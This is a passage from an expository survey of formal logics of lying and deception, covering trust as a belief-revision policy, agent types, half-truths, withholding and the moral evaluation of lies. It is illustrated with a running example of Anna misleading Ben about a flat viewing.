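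They also examine a weaker notion of belief, on which people believe whatever they think more likely than not. Under this notion, liars may even have an advantage, because truth-tellers have to stick to the truth and their audience may start from different probabilities.

The remedy works for beliefs about facts but not for beliefs about beliefs. This is a serious limit for a theory of deception, because a deceiver such as Anna also relies on what Ben believes about her. The account also does not explain why repetition works. Van Eijck (2017), in *Public Lies and How to Recover From Them*, set out to describe brainwashing by repeated public lies, but the later paper treats brainwashing simply as a lie that changes convictions.

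A revising hearer easily recovers the facts, but he may draw the wrong conclusion about the speaker. In van Ditmarsch's model, such a hearer ranks events as well as worlds by plausibility. The hearer considers it most plausible that an announcement is truthful, less plausible that it is a bluff, and least plausible that it is a lie. He combines the two rankings by applying the ranking of events first and using his old ranking of worlds only to break ties.

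Suppose the letting agent has corrected Anna's lie and Ben wonders why she said "Sunday". If he is certain that she knew the day, he concludes that she lied. But if his model includes even a very implausible world where she had the day wrong, he considers an honest mistake in that world more plausible than a lie in any other. He then believes the right day and excuses Anna. Van Ditmarsch thinks people normally interpret one another this charitably, which may well be true, and a liar can count on it. Anna hardly needs the excuse in this logic, though, because hearers do not adapt to lies they have detected, so Ben would believe her next time even if he had caught her.

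### Is the sceptic sceptical?

Unlike a sceptical person in the ordinary sense, who doubts claims that lack support, the sceptical hearer doubts only claims that contradict what he already believes. On any question where he has no opinion, he believes the first thing he hears, from anyone. He therefore believes Anna's original lie, just as the credulous hearer does, even if he is certain that she wants the flat for herself.

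Kooi and Renne call this kind of update "cautious", and Li and van Eijck keep the word. It is not much better, since a cautious person would hesitate before accepting an unsupported claim; "stubborn" would be closer. Li and van Eijck report that van Ditmarsch's later test also requires the hearer to consider it possible that the speaker believes what she says. Li and van Eijck drop this condition because audiences can rarely tell what powerful liars are thinking. The condition at least concerns the speaker, but it would not protect Ben either. He has no idea which day Anna believes it is, so he considers it possible that she believes it is Sunday, and he never asks what she stands to gain by saying so.

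The test helps a hearer with many well-founded beliefs catch many lies, and it keeps him from being repeatedly talked into changing his mind. But it relies on what he already knew, so a deceiver who knows the limits of that knowledge can lie about anything beyond them.

### Holding contradictory information

All three hearers must avoid contradiction or end up believing everything. *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch, 2026) removes this assumption by using a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction need not imply everything. A formula in this logic can be true, false, or both, and if it is both, the formula and its negation each count as true. An operator marks formulas as consistent, and a contradiction implies everything only if it concerns a formula marked this way.

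Ben's model now needs a third world, where "the viewing is on Sunday" is both true and false. When Anna says "Sunday", Ben loses his arrows to the world where that sentence is only false. When the letting agent then says "not Sunday", he loses his arrows to the world where it is only true. He keeps his arrows to the third world, so he has contradictory information about the day, but he does not conclude unrelated things, such as that the rent is zero.

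Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch took their inspiration from Coup, a game in which players may lie about their cards and opponents may challenge them to show one. A player who hears contradictory claims suspects a lie and issues a challenge, rather than coming to believe everything. In one of the paper's examples, a player announces that she has no clubs and later tells one opponent privately that the announcement was unreliable. He challenges her, and she shows a spade, which reveals that the announcement was true. The paper models showing the card as an event that resets the contradictory value to true or false, after which both opponents know whether the announcement was true.

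This is closer to how people handle conflicting reports than believing everything would be. However, the reset does not depend on which card the player originally held, so the logic does not guarantee that recovery leads back to the truth. Another announcement, that the viewing is on Saturday and that this information is consistent, would remove Ben's last arrows. He could revise his beliefs instead, but that again requires a plausibility ranking, and Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch admit that the approach then loses its main advantage, economy.

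Adding the speaker also causes problems. In one version, she has no arrows at the contradictory world and so believes everything, which makes a lie indistinguishable from an error or a random malfunction. In another, she takes the claim to be both true and false, so she is confused rather than lying. The difference between a lie and an error hardly matters for communicating databases, which this logic was partly designed to serve, because a faulty record needs correcting whatever caused it. But Ben needs to know the cause to decide whether to ring the letting agent or ask Anna again.

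## Trust as a relation between hearer and source

The credulous, sceptical and revising hearers all treat Anna as they would treat the letting agent, but people trust some sources more than others. Ben might take the letting agent's word over his own memory and still phone someone to check a rival's tip before acting on it.

Several logicians therefore make acceptance depend on the source as well as the content. In *A Matter of Trust*, Rodenhäuser (2014) borrows an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which someone learns that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle from a tabloid, a serious newspaper, an article in *Nature* or his own eyes. The content is the same each time, but each source produces a firmer belief than the one before. After seeing the tigers, he would learn nothing new from the tabloid, whereas a tabloid reader would still learn something by seeing them. Rodenhäuser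 concludes that the firmness comes from the hearer's relation to the source.

### Trust as a policy for changing beliefs

Rodenhäuser represents this relation by a *dynamic attitude*, a function that takes the hearer's plausibility ranking and a statement φ and returns a new ranking. The hearer applies this function whenever the source makes a statement. Hearing the same statement twice must have the same effect as hearing it once.

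The attitudes form a scale. The last column assumes a hearer who believed ¬φ but had not ruled φ out for certain.

| Attitude | What the hearer does with φ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Infallible trust | Discards every world where φ is false | Believes φ irrevocably |
| Strong trust | Ranks every φ-world above every other world | Believes φ firmly |
| Moderate trust | Moves the best φ-worlds to the top and breaks ties elsewhere in favour of φ | Believes φ |
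| Minimal trust | Moves only the best φ-worlds to the top | Believes φ, but less firmly |
| Semi-trust | Puts the best φ-worlds level with the most plausible worlds | Is undecided |
| Weak semi-trust | Makes the best φ-worlds at least as plausible as the worst of the others | Treats φ as at least a remote possibility |
| Bare semi-trust | Checks only that φ is still possible | Changes nothing |

Strong trust is the radical upgrade that a revising hearer can use, and minimal trust is the conservative upgrade. Many people treat a weather forecast with semi-trust. If they expected sunshine and the forecast is for rain, they don't come to believe that it will rain, but they take an umbrella.

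Distrust is a separate policy, under which the hearer reacts to a source's saying φ as he would if a trusted source had said ¬φ. Rodenhäuser models this on the liar in Raymond Smullyan's logic puzzles, whose statements are always false. For example, if such a liar says he doesn't live on the island, he does live there.

A speaker can exploit this form of distrust as easily as trust. If Anna knows that Ben will believe the opposite of what she says, she can tell him truthfully that the viewing is on Saturday, and he will turn up on Sunday. Rodenhäuser calls such a statement a sincere lie and finds one in the film *Pirates of the Caribbean*, where Jack Sparrow tells two guards that he plans to steal a ship. One guard argues that Sparrow would not have told them if it were true.

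Anna has to know which policy Ben follows. In the multi-agent version of the theory, each agent has an attitude towards every other, and these attitudes can differ from world to world, so Anna may be unsure how far Ben trusts her. If he might either trust or distrust her, neither "Saturday" nor "Sunday" is certain to mislead him, and the wrong choice would send him to the viewing.

The scale also affects what counts as honest. For Rodenhäuser, a statement is honest towards a hearer if the speaker already has the attitude to it that the hearer's trust would produce in him. If he trusts her minimally, she has to believe what she says. If he trusts her strongly, she has to believe it strongly, and if he trusts her infallibly, she has to know it.

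A speaker can meet this standard and still overstate weak evidence. Suppose she believes φ, but not strongly, and her audience trusts her strongly. Asserting φ would be dishonest. Saying "I believe φ" would be honest, but may not persuade anyone who already knew her opinion. If "know" means having a true belief that no further true information would overturn, she can instead say "I know φ". Anyone who believes φ also strongly believes that they know it in this sense, so her claim meets the standard and convinces the audience. Rodenhäuser's example is the Bush administration's claim to know that there were weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. He suggests that the standard should also require speakers to disclose their evidence. This seems right, because the audience trusts her without seeing how little evidence she has.

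A trusted speaker cannot always make a hearer undecided. Suppose Ben considers only Saturday and Sunday possible and ranks Saturday higher. Rodenhäuser proves that if Ben trusts all his sources at least minimally, nothing they tell him can make the two days equally plausible to him, because each message leaves his ranking unchanged, reverses it or rules out a day. A semi-trusted source can make him undecided with one sentence. A deceiver who only wants to create doubt is therefore better off being semi-trusted.

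### When the hearer does not know what kind of source it is

Ben may not know whether to trust somebody. Rodenhäuser assumes that each hearer has settled on a policy, and suggests that such uncertainty may amount to semi-trust. The agent-types approach instead allows the hearer to be uncertain about how the source behaves. *Reasoning about Agent Types*, a conference talk by a logician from Tsinghua University, applies this approach to Smullyan's puzzles and to reasoning about unknown types in general.

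A type is a condition on what a source may say. A truth-teller says φ only if φ is true, a liar says φ only if φ is false, and a bluffer may say φ in either case. (Bluffing here is broader than saying something on which one has no opinion.) Each possible world specifies both the facts and the source's type. When the source says φ, the hearer discards the worlds in which a source of that type could not have said it.

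Suppose Ben asks Dan, the concierge, which day the viewing is, and Dan knows the answer. Ben doesn't know the day or Dan's type, so he starts with six possible worlds. Dan says, "The viewing is on Saturday and I am a liar."

| Dan's type | The viewing is on Saturday | The viewing is on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller | discarded | discarded |
| Liar | discarded | remains |
| Bluffer | remains | remains |

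A truth-teller could not call himself a liar. A liar could say the sentence only if it were false. Its second half would be true of him, so its first half must be false. If Ben already knew that Dan was not a bluffer, he would learn from this one sentence that Dan is a liar and that the viewing is on Sunday.

Ben can also find out the day of the viewing without learning the speaker's type. He asks, "If I asked you whether it's on Saturday, would you say yes?" If it is on Saturday, a truth-teller would say yes to the simple question and reports this correctly. A liar would say no, but lies about that too, so he also answers yes. If the viewing is on Sunday, both answer no, so a careful questioner can learn as much from a consistent liar as from a truth-teller.

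Bluffers cause much more trouble because they might say anything. No answer from Dan can rule out the worlds in which he is a bluffer, and in those worlds his answers give Ben no information about the day. If Ben starts out thinking that Dan may be a bluffer, he can't become certain of the day however much he questions Dan, so he has to check with someone else.

Anna doesn't belong to any of these types. She tells the truth about most things and lies about the flat because she wants it. One could add a type for people who lie about flats, but Ben would have to think of it beforehand, and the model would still not explain why they lie about flats but not train times.

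### Beliefs that rest on trusted data

The theories so far describe how a trusting hearer changes his mind. Jiang, Naumov and Zhang (2025), in *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs*, build trust into the belief operator. They add public announcements to an earlier logic of trust-based beliefs and open with a real deception. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report two explosions at the White House. Within two minutes the S&P 500 fell by 0.95%, wiping out $136.5 billion in stock value. One explanation was that automated trading programs had reacted to the report.

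The logic has data variables, such as the content of the tweet, in place of speakers. A variable is trustworthy in a world if it reflects the facts there. Whether anyone trusts it is a separate matter. The formula B_X^T φ means that, for somebody who trusts the data in T, the data in X support the belief φ. It is true if φ holds in every world that meets two conditions:

- all the data in X, and all data published so far, have the same values there as in the actual world;
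- all the data in T are trustworthy there.

Three worlds are enough for the example.

| World | White House | Tweet | Is the tweet trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | safe | about a wedding | yes |
| w2 (actual) | safe | reports explosions | no |
| w3 | attacked | reports explosions | yes |

Before the tweet appears, someone who trusts the Associated Press considers w1 and w3 possible. The tweet rules out w1, leaving only w3, so he believes that there has been an attack and that the economy is about to decline. This does not violate the ban on false public announcements, because the announcement reveals only the tweet's content. His false belief comes from trusting the tweet.

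The hackers know the content in advance, so they consider only w2 and w3 possible. In both worlds, the tweet would lead trusting readers to expect a decline, so the hackers know its effect before they send it. The logic can express this knowledge as a formula.

The new Commutativity axiom makes such predictions systematic. Suppose some data Y are about to be published. After publication, a person who has data X and trusts T will believe φ exactly when a person who already had both X and Y, and trusted T, would have believed before publication that φ would hold afterwards. Learning Y early therefore leads to the same belief about φ as reading it with everyone else, provided that φ is evaluated after publication. The timing matters because φ may itself be about what people believe, which publication can change.

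Jiang and colleagues prove that their axioms are strongly complete, which means that whatever follows from a set of assumptions in every model can be derived from those assumptions using the axioms. Commutativity is the only axiom that connects trust-based belief with publication, so it fully describes how the two interact in this logic.

They also show that a computer can check in polynomial time whether a given formula holds in a given finite model, even though the number of possible sets of published data doubles with each new variable. Their algorithm works out in advance which sets the formula requires, and there is at most one for each part of the formula. A deceiver with an accurate model could therefore quickly check what a particular leak would make people believe. Finding the best leak is a further task, since there may be very many to check.

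The logic does not specify what people should trust. If the published data do not fit any world where the trusted data are trustworthy, the hearer believes everything, as the credulous hearer does after an unbelievable lie. Jiang and colleagues note that he then has to change whom or what he trusts, but they do not address how.

### How trust changes

Rodenhäuser also keeps trust fixed while messages arrive, and admits that this is unrealistic. A logic of group announcements by Perrotin and co-authors lets trust change. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, each agent has a set of agents he trusts and a belief base, a stock of beliefs from which his other beliefs follow. When a group publicly announces some of its beliefs, the agent uses his belief base to update whom he trusts. This reverses the logic of trust-based beliefs, in which trust determines belief. The system's proposed axioms have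 not been proved complete, and agents can announce only beliefs of a restricted form.

If trust depends on belief, a deceiver can manipulate the beliefs that support it. Anna might first convince Ben that she has just renewed the lease on her own flat. This claim isn't about the viewing, but believing it gives Ben a reason to trust what she later says about the viewing.

In *Extending Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Express Misinformation*, Chow (2020) treats intention, misinformation and trust as separate components of deception. His two logics of misinformation describe a hearer who notices that a message φ contradicts what he knows. In one logic the hearer ignores φ, and in the other he accepts its negation, ¬φ. Chow proves that the two are equivalent in two-valued logic, where every statement is either true or false. A hearer who notices the contradiction has already ruled out φ, so accepting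 ¬φ adds nothing. Distrust in Rodenhäuser's sense is stronger, because it makes even a hearer with no opinion about φ believe ¬φ.

Chow classifies messages by whether they conflict with what the receiver thinks he knows. In his example, Bill tells Alice that whales are mammals, and she doubts it. The message conflicts with her beliefs, so it could count as deception for her, even though it is true and Bill means well. Anna's lie would not count, because Ben has no opinion about the day. The definition suits a theory of how people react to suspected lies, but it does not cover successful lies.

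Chow's third logic makes trust variable and calculates it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. As a simple illustration, not Chow's own definition, let n be the number of Anna's statements that Ben has found true minus the number he has found false, and let his trust be 1/(1 + e^(−n)). He starts at 0.5. After one true statement his trust is 0.73, and if he then catches her lying, it drops back to 0.5. After five true statements it is 0.993, and catching a lie lowers it only to 0.982. Under any rule that flattens out in this way, a speaker with a long good record loses little trust when caught in a lie. A hearer could count each lie more heavily than each truth, but this would affect only the lies he catches.

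### Trust that a speaker builds up in order to spend

Ben may learn very little from a record like this about what Anna will do when the flat comes up. Suppose he thinks there is a 60% chance that she always tells the truth, a 20% chance that she lies at random half the time, and a 20% chance that she is patient, meaning she tells the truth until something she wants is at stake and then lies. The chance that she will lie about the viewing is then 30%.

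Anna now tells Ben ten things about other matters, and all ten turn out to be true. A random liar would do this only about once in a thousand attempts, so Ben can almost rule out that she is one. But a patient liar was as certain to do it as an honest friend. The chance that Anna is honest rises to about 75%, and the chance that she is a patient liar to about 25%. The chance of a lie about the viewing has fallen only from 30% to 25%, and another hundred true statements would not lower it further.

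The record does show that Anna is well informed, and her lie works only if Ben believes this. A speaker who plans ahead can therefore tell the truth about small things so that the hearer believes one lie about something large. One of the experiments discussed later tests this strategy.

Pezlar (2026), in *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge*, finds a similar weakness in trust in computer programs. In Pezlar's logic, checking that a claim is true justifies trusting it, and trusted claims can support further trusted claims, but trusting a claim doesn't guarantee that one can check it. Trust would be pointless if it did, because people need it for claims they can't check themselves. A patient liar can therefore wait for such a claim before deceiving the hearer.

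Those who base acceptance on the source can reply that nobody has to trust Anna about everything. Rodenhäuser formalizes this with *mixtures*, which apply one attitude if the hearer's present state meets a certain condition and another if it does not. For example, a hearer may believe the actor Tom Cruise about being a star but ignore him on spiritual matters, or trust her own eyes unless she believes she is drunk.

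Ben could adopt a rule of the same form, and trust Anna as long as he believes that she wants him to get the flat (g), but ignore her otherwise. This corrects a fault of the believed announcement, which even a suspicious Ben accepted. It does not help Ben in the original story, where he wrongly believes g. Restricting trust to certain topics has the same problem, because Ben has to know which topics tempt Anna to lie, and he can't learn this from his ten successful checks, which were all on other topics.

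Ben does better to limit his trust according to what he could lose. A topic in Rodenhäuser's theory can be any set of propositions, so Ben can group the statements that would cause him serious loss if they were false and only semi-trust Anna on those. He can do this without judging her motives. When she says "Sunday", he stays undecided and rings the letting agent, despite her good record.

This rule also makes Ben check up on honest friends, and it leaves him without an answer when he can't check. Anna may also evade it with a smaller lie. If she mentions in passing that the letting agent's office is closed until Monday, Ben has no reason to think that much depends on it, so he believes her and doesn't ring the office.

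## Putting intentions into the logic: lies, half-truths and silence

Anna wants Ben to think there is no point in ringing the letting agent, so she tells him the office is closed until Monday. She does not care what he believes about office hours. None of the logics so far can express her purpose, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues deliberately leave such purposes out of their account.

Philosophers who define lying by its intention object that agent announcement logic describes a change of belief, which is not enough for deception. It counts some statements as lies even though the speaker didn't intend to deceive. Suppose Anna says, as a joke, that the viewing is on Sunday at midnight, and Ben takes her seriously. She believed the statement was false and he now believes it, so the logic treats it as a successful lie. The logic also misses some deceptions. If Anna makes a true remark because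 it will mislead Ben, the logic treats it as an ordinary truthful announcement. If she misleads him by keeping quiet, there is no announcement to analyse.

### Belief, intention and communication

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, add two operators to belief. I_a φ means that a intends φ, and C_ab φ means that a communicates φ to b, in words or otherwise. Both work like B: I_a φ is true if φ holds in every world compatible with what a intends, and C_ab φ if φ holds in every world compatible with what a communicates to b. At least one such world always exists, so nobody can intend or communicate a contradiction. Whoever communicates a sentence also communicates everything that follows from it, and does so knowingly and on purpose.

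These operators are enough to define several kinds of dishonesty.

| Act | Formula |
|---|---|
| Lie about truth | C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ |
| Lie about truthfulness | C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b B_a σ |
| Lie with objective φ | C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b φ ∧ ¬B_a B_b φ ∧ B_a B_b (σ → φ) |
| Bullshit | C_ab σ ∧ ¬B_a σ ∧ ¬B_a ¬σ |
| Withholding σ | ¬C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a ¬B_b σ |
| Half-truth σ, to reach δ | C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a B_b σ ∧ ¬B_a B_b δ ∧ B_a B_b (σ → δ) ∧ B_a ¬δ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬δ ∧ I_a B_b δ |

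The first two definitions come from the philosopher James Mahon. He needs the second to cover cases like that of a crime boss who has found out that one of his men is an FBI agent, and tells the man that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss can't expect the agent to believe this, but he wants the agent to think that his boss believes it.

Anna's remark about the office is a lie with an objective. Here σ is "the office is closed until Monday" and φ is "ringing is pointless". Anna wants Ben to believe φ, doesn't think he believes it yet, and thinks he would take φ to follow from σ. The formula does not require her to want him to believe σ. In one of Sakama and colleagues' examples, a woman tells a telephone salesman that she has something on the stove, but she only wants him to accept that she can't talk.

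In "bullshit", a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, the speaker has no belief either way about what he says, as in bluffing, and need not care whether the hearer is convinced. For example, a financial consultant who charges by the hour may recommend a share without knowing whether it is a good buy. A salesman on commission who praises a product he knows nothing about does want the customer to believe him, so Sakama and colleagues add the condition I_a B_b σ and call this intentional bullshit.

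A speaker who communicates σ and intends the hearer to believe it is doing exactly one of three things, which are being sincere, lying and bullshitting. One lie is enough to make a whole message a lie. A job applicant who truthfully claims to type well and falsely claims to be good at technical writing has lied about the two together, but not about the typing. Someone who never intends to give up a belief he holds cannot lie to himself. Nor can anyone bullshit about their own beliefs, since introspection always settles what those are. Adding "I believe" to a bluff therefore turns it into a lie, an odd result that this logic shares with agent announcement logic.

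### How a true statement misleads

Sakama and colleagues introduce the half-truth with an example. John wants to marry Mary. He has just got a permanent job, but the company is close to bankruptcy and he does not expect a stable income. He tells her about the job and leaves out the rest, hoping she will think his income is secure. To represent this in an epistemic model, let σ be "John has a permanent job" and δ be "John will have a stable income".

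| World | Permanent job? | Stable income? | John's arrows lead to | Mary's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | yes | no | w | u, v |
| u | yes | yes | u | u, v |
| v | no | no | v | u, v |

Before John speaks, Mary has no opinion about his income, but she believes σ → δ because it is true at both u and v. When John truthfully announces σ, she keeps only her arrows to worlds where he believes σ, so only her arrows to u remain. She now believes that he will have a stable income.

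John has said nothing false. Mary already held the false premise that a permanent job brings a stable income. A liar who wants Mary to believe δ can simply assert it, but John has to predict what she will infer from his news. He therefore has to know that she holds the premise, which is why the definition includes B_a B_b (σ → δ). If Mary has read about the company's troubles, she also has an arrow to w, and she learns from his news only that he has the job. If she has heard that the company hands out permanent contracts instead of the pay rises it can't afford, the same news will make her worry about his income.

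John must also avoid saying too much. Sakama and colleagues remark that two statements may each lead the hearer to δ although the two together would not. This is true of people, but their logic does not allow it. They write "σ leads b to δ" as an ordinary conditional, and anyone who believes σ → δ also believes (σ ∧ τ) → δ, for any τ. By this formula, Mary would still conclude that John's income was secure if he added that the company was nearly bankrupt. The conditional beliefs of a plausibility model avoid this mistake. Mary can believe δ on the condition that John has a permanent job, and ¬δ on the condition that he has a permanent job with a failing company.

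### Attempts and successes

Anna's dishonesty depends only on her own beliefs, her intentions and what she communicates, but whether she deceives Ben depends on the effect on him. Sakama and colleagues express this difference with a causal connective, ⇒. The formula LIE_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b σ means that a's lie causes b to believe σ. They define deception by bullshit, withholding and half-truth in the same way. If Anna lies but Ben has already rung the letting agent and ignores her, she has not deceived him.

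The causal connective rules out cases where a did nothing to bring about b's belief. Under an earlier definition by O'Neill, a deceives b if a intends b to believe something that a believes is false, and b does believe it. Suppose Ben has misread the day on a website, and Anna is delighted and hopes he won't find out. By O'Neill's definition she has deceived him, although she has done nothing.

The newer definition also has a gap. Sakama and colleagues describe deception as causing a false belief, but their formula does not require σ to be false. If Anna's lie happens to be true, Ben ends up with a true belief but still counts as deceived under the formula. Adding ¬σ would fix this.

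### Silence and the April Fool

A job applicant who keeps quiet about a criminal record so that the employer won't know about it is withholding information. Every liar also withholds information, since someone who asserts σ while believing ¬σ is withholding ¬σ. So does everyone who tells a half-truth, as John did when he didn't mention his income.

The logic treats every silence as deliberate. Under one of its axioms, if a does not communicate φ, then a intends not to communicate φ, so the logic cannot represent someone who forgets to mention something. A deceitful speaker differs from a forgetful one in also intending that the hearer not believe φ. This definition fits only the simplest cases, in which the hearer remains ignorant. Silence can also give hearers false beliefs, but only if they expected something other than silence.

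Raymond Smullyan, whose liar puzzles came up earlier, met such a case as a child. On the morning of 1 April 1925 he was in bed with flu, and his brother Emile promised to deceive him "as you have never been deceived before". Raymond waited all day for the trick, but nothing happened. Late that night Emile pointed out that Raymond had expected a trick and hadn't got one, so Emile had fooled him after all.

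Emile's promise left open how he would carry it out. Icard's *The Surprise Deception Paradox* models this with four possibilities: Emile deceives Raymond only by doing something, only by doing nothing, in both ways, or not at all. At first Raymond finds all four equally plausible. When he hears the promise, he applies a default, a rule for what such words normally mean, and ranks "only by doing something" highest. The formula for this is [⇑D]B(d⁺ ∧ ¬d⁻), where D is the promise, [⇑D] is a radical upgrade with D, d⁺ means that Emile deceives Raymond by an action, and d⁻ means that he does so by omission.

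Icard finds two deceptions in the story. Emile's promise was an action, and it made Raymond falsely believe that the trick would consist only of an action. Emile's inactivity then deceived Raymond a second time, because Raymond kept ruling out the possibility that was coming true. The actual world is therefore the one where Emile deceives by both action and omission. Emile's questions that night lead Raymond to this conclusion in steps. First Raymond admits that he had expected an action. Then he gives up this belief, which leaves the other three possibilities equally plausible. Next he rules out deception by omission alone, and finally he accepts that it was both.

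Afterwards Raymond lay awake over a puzzle. If Emile had not deceived him, he had not got what he expected, so he had been deceived. If Emile had deceived him, he had got what he expected, so he had not been deceived. Icard rejects both arguments. The first rests on the false assumption that Emile did not deceive him. The second fails because someone who correctly expects to be deceived can still be wrong about how.

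The trick might have failed if Raymond had considered every method. Icard compares Emile's promise with the surprise examination, in which a teacher announces an exam next week on a day the students won't foresee. The students rule out the last day because they would know by the evening before. They then rule out the day before that, and so on until no day is left. Raymond could have eliminated the three forms of deception in the same way, but he never thought of omission, which left him open to surprise.

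Icard's formal definition of omission is weaker than his account of the story. Under the definition, Emile deceives Raymond about ψ by omission if no message would leave Raymond deceived about ψ. Being deceived about ψ requires believing ¬ψ, and Raymond's beliefs are consistent, so no message can leave him deceived about a logical truth. The definition therefore implies that Emile always deceives him by omission about every logical truth. The story depends on a comparison between what Emile did and what Raymond expected him to do, but the definition does not include expectations.

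### Was it a lie?

By the usual definition the promise was not a lie, because Emile believed what he said. Icard leaves open whether misleading defaults might count as lies in a wider sense, since some philosophers count it as lying to say something true in order to suggest something false. Widening the definition would gain little here, because the promise already fits the definition of a half-truth: Emile said something he believed, knew which conclusion Raymond would draw, believed that conclusion false and kept quiet about it. The promise also came true only because Raymond misunderstood it. Emile fooled him by doing nothing, which would not have worked if Raymond had allowed for that kind of trick.

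The silence that followed seems even less like a lie. Mahon's definition requires a statement, and Emile made none that afternoon.

But an agreement can change this. Suppose Anna has promised to text Ben by Thursday evening if the viewing is on Saturday. She knows that it is, but sends nothing. If Ben relies on the promise, he drops his arrows to worlds where she believes it is on Saturday, just as he would if she had said "Sunday". In the numbers riddle, van Ditmarsch notes that Bill's "That's a lie" can point out an illegal move, a breach of the protocol that both players know. Failing to act can also breach a protocol, and if the other player takes the failure for compliance, it misleads him exactly as a false statement would.

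Anna's silence is therefore a lie in any sense that matters to Ben. It also satisfies the formula for a lie, since Sakama and colleagues count any way of informing someone as communication, and by agreement her silence means "not Saturday". But their logic can't derive that meaning from the agreement because, as they concede, it can't express promises, expectations or obligations. This leaves whoever builds the model to decide beforehand what a silence communicates. Emile's case is different because the brothers had no such agreement. Raymond expected Emile to act, but Emile had never undertaken to do so.

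### Judging dishonest acts

Sakama and colleagues use their definitions to rank the forms of dishonesty. Under their maxims, agents should lie, bullshit and withhold information no more than their objective requires, and should prefer half-truths to withholding, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to lying. They suggest that an agent caught telling a half-truth may still deserve to be trusted not to lie, whereas one caught lying deserves no trust. The preference for half-truths over withholding is doubtful, because John's half-truth led Mary to a false belief about his income that she would not have formed if he had said nothing about his job.

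Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, use a program to apply competing moral theories to such cases. Their example comes from Sartre's story *The Wall*. Pablo, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, believes that his comrade Ramon is hiding at his family's house. In their simplified version of the plot, Pablo first tells his interrogators that Ramon is in Madrid and later that he is in the cemetery. Ramon happens to be in the cemetery, so the second lie leads to his death.

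The program labels the first statement an objective lie because it is false, and the second an erroneous lie because it is true. It then computes the consequences of each reply twice, once from Pablo's beliefs and once from the facts.

| Moral theory | "Madrid" | "The cemetery" |
|---|---|---|
| Never lie (Kant) | forbidden | forbidden |
| Lie only to those who do not deserve the truth (Constant) | permitted | permitted |
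| Choose the best expected results | permitted, if Pablo then tries to escape | forbidden |
| Choose the best actual results | permitted | forbidden |

Theories that agree on this case can disagree when the facts change slightly. If we replace the questioner, a known murderer, with a friend who has a private motive for killing Ramon, the rule based on Constant forbids the cemetery lie, but a variant that excuses lies whenever honesty would do more harm still permits it.

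The program represents less of the speaker's mental state than the logic of Sakama and colleagues does. It classifies a statement as dishonest if the speaker does not believe it, and does not represent an intention to deceive. It also treats anything the speaker does not believe as something he believes false, so it cannot represent bullshit. These simplifications matter little in Pablo's case, where his purpose is obvious. But Emile believed his promise and it came true, so the program would classify it as "objective truth", meaning a statement that is both honest and correct.

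### Combining intentions with updates

The main objection to the logic of belief, intention and communication is that each formula describes a single moment. The logic can express that Anna's lie caused Ben's belief, but it has no rule for working out what he believes after hearing her. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a temporal or dynamic logic would handle changes in the hearer's beliefs better. They reply that dishonesty does not depend on its effect. That is true of their definitions, but a speaker choosing between two remarks needs to know how each would change what the hearer believes.

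Having only one moment also creates a problem for the maxims. To tell a lie with objective φ, Anna must not believe that Ben believes φ. Suppose she is sure that if she tells this lie, he believes φ. By introspection she believes that she is telling it, so she must also believe that he believes φ, which the definition rules out. Nobody in this logic can therefore tell a lie with an objective while believing that it works. One of the maxims forbids agents to tell a bigger lie when they believe that a smaller one would also work. As Sakama and colleagues formalize it, every liar obeys this maxim, because the formula forbids something that was already impossible. Anna needs to be able to believe that Ben does not believe φ yet and that he will once she has spoken.

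Guiraud, Herzig and Lorini had already combined the two approaches in *Speech acts as announcements* (2009). Their logic has a belief operator and a goal operator, here written G_a φ for "a wants φ". Following the philosopher Paul Grice, they treat an assertion as a speaker's expression of what she wants the hearer to believe. They model Anna's assertion of σ to Ben as an announcement of G_a B_b σ, "Anna wants Ben to believe σ". The update deletes belief arrows to worlds where this formula is false and leaves all goals unchanged.

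Other speech acts add conditions. To inform Ben of σ, Anna must believe that he has no opinion about it, and to confirm σ, she must believe that he already believes it. A request is an assertion that she wants him to adopt a goal, and it achieves its purpose if he is disposed to adopt the goals she lets him know about. An assertion succeeds as soon as the hearer recognises what the speaker wants him to believe, whether or not he thinks she is honest. Anna's assertion can therefore succeed even when Ben sees through her and her deception fails.

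The axioms for this update give the exact condition under which Ben believes Anna's "Sunday". With p for "the viewing is on Saturday", he believes ¬p after her assertion if and only if he believed beforehand that

G_a B_b ¬p → ¬p

In words, Ben must believe that if Anna wants him to think the viewing is on Sunday, then it is on Sunday. The corresponding condition in agent announcement logic concerned only her competence, so even a suspicious Ben believed her. This condition also concerns her aims. If Ben thinks she would want him to believe "Sunday" whichever day it was, her assertion removes none of his arrows and he stays undecided.

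The combination can also describe what John was doing. Before he speaks, he wants Mary to believe δ, believes that δ is false, and believes that she will believe δ after he asserts σ. The last belief is about the future, so it does not conflict with his knowing that she has no opinion yet. His assertion reveals that he wants her to believe σ. The model still contains his other goal, that she believe δ, which he has not announced. The update then determines whether she comes to believe δ, so the definition no longer needs a separate causal connective.

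This answers most of the objection, but the logic still can't handle some cases of belief revision. If a hearer was certain that the speaker did not want him to believe σ, he loses all his arrows when she asserts it. Guiraud and colleagues leave this problem open. The logic also can't represent Ben deciding to go on Sunday because of what he has heard, since announcements never change goals.

The larger gap is in the condition for belief. The initial model assumes Ben is convinced that if Anna wants him to think the viewing is on Sunday, then it is. Her wish to have the flat for herself is a good reason to doubt this, but no axiom connects her wish to his conviction, so Ben can be certain that she wants the flat and still take her word for the day.

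## Hearers who reason about what the speaker wants

Ben can relate what Anna says to what she wants by asking what she would say in each situation. Suppose he knows that she either wants to help him, and would name the right day, or wants the flat for herself, and would name the wrong one. If she says "Sunday", then either she wants to help and the viewing is on Sunday, or she wants the flat and it is on Saturday. He can't yet tell which, but once he learns either the day or what she wants, he can work out the other.

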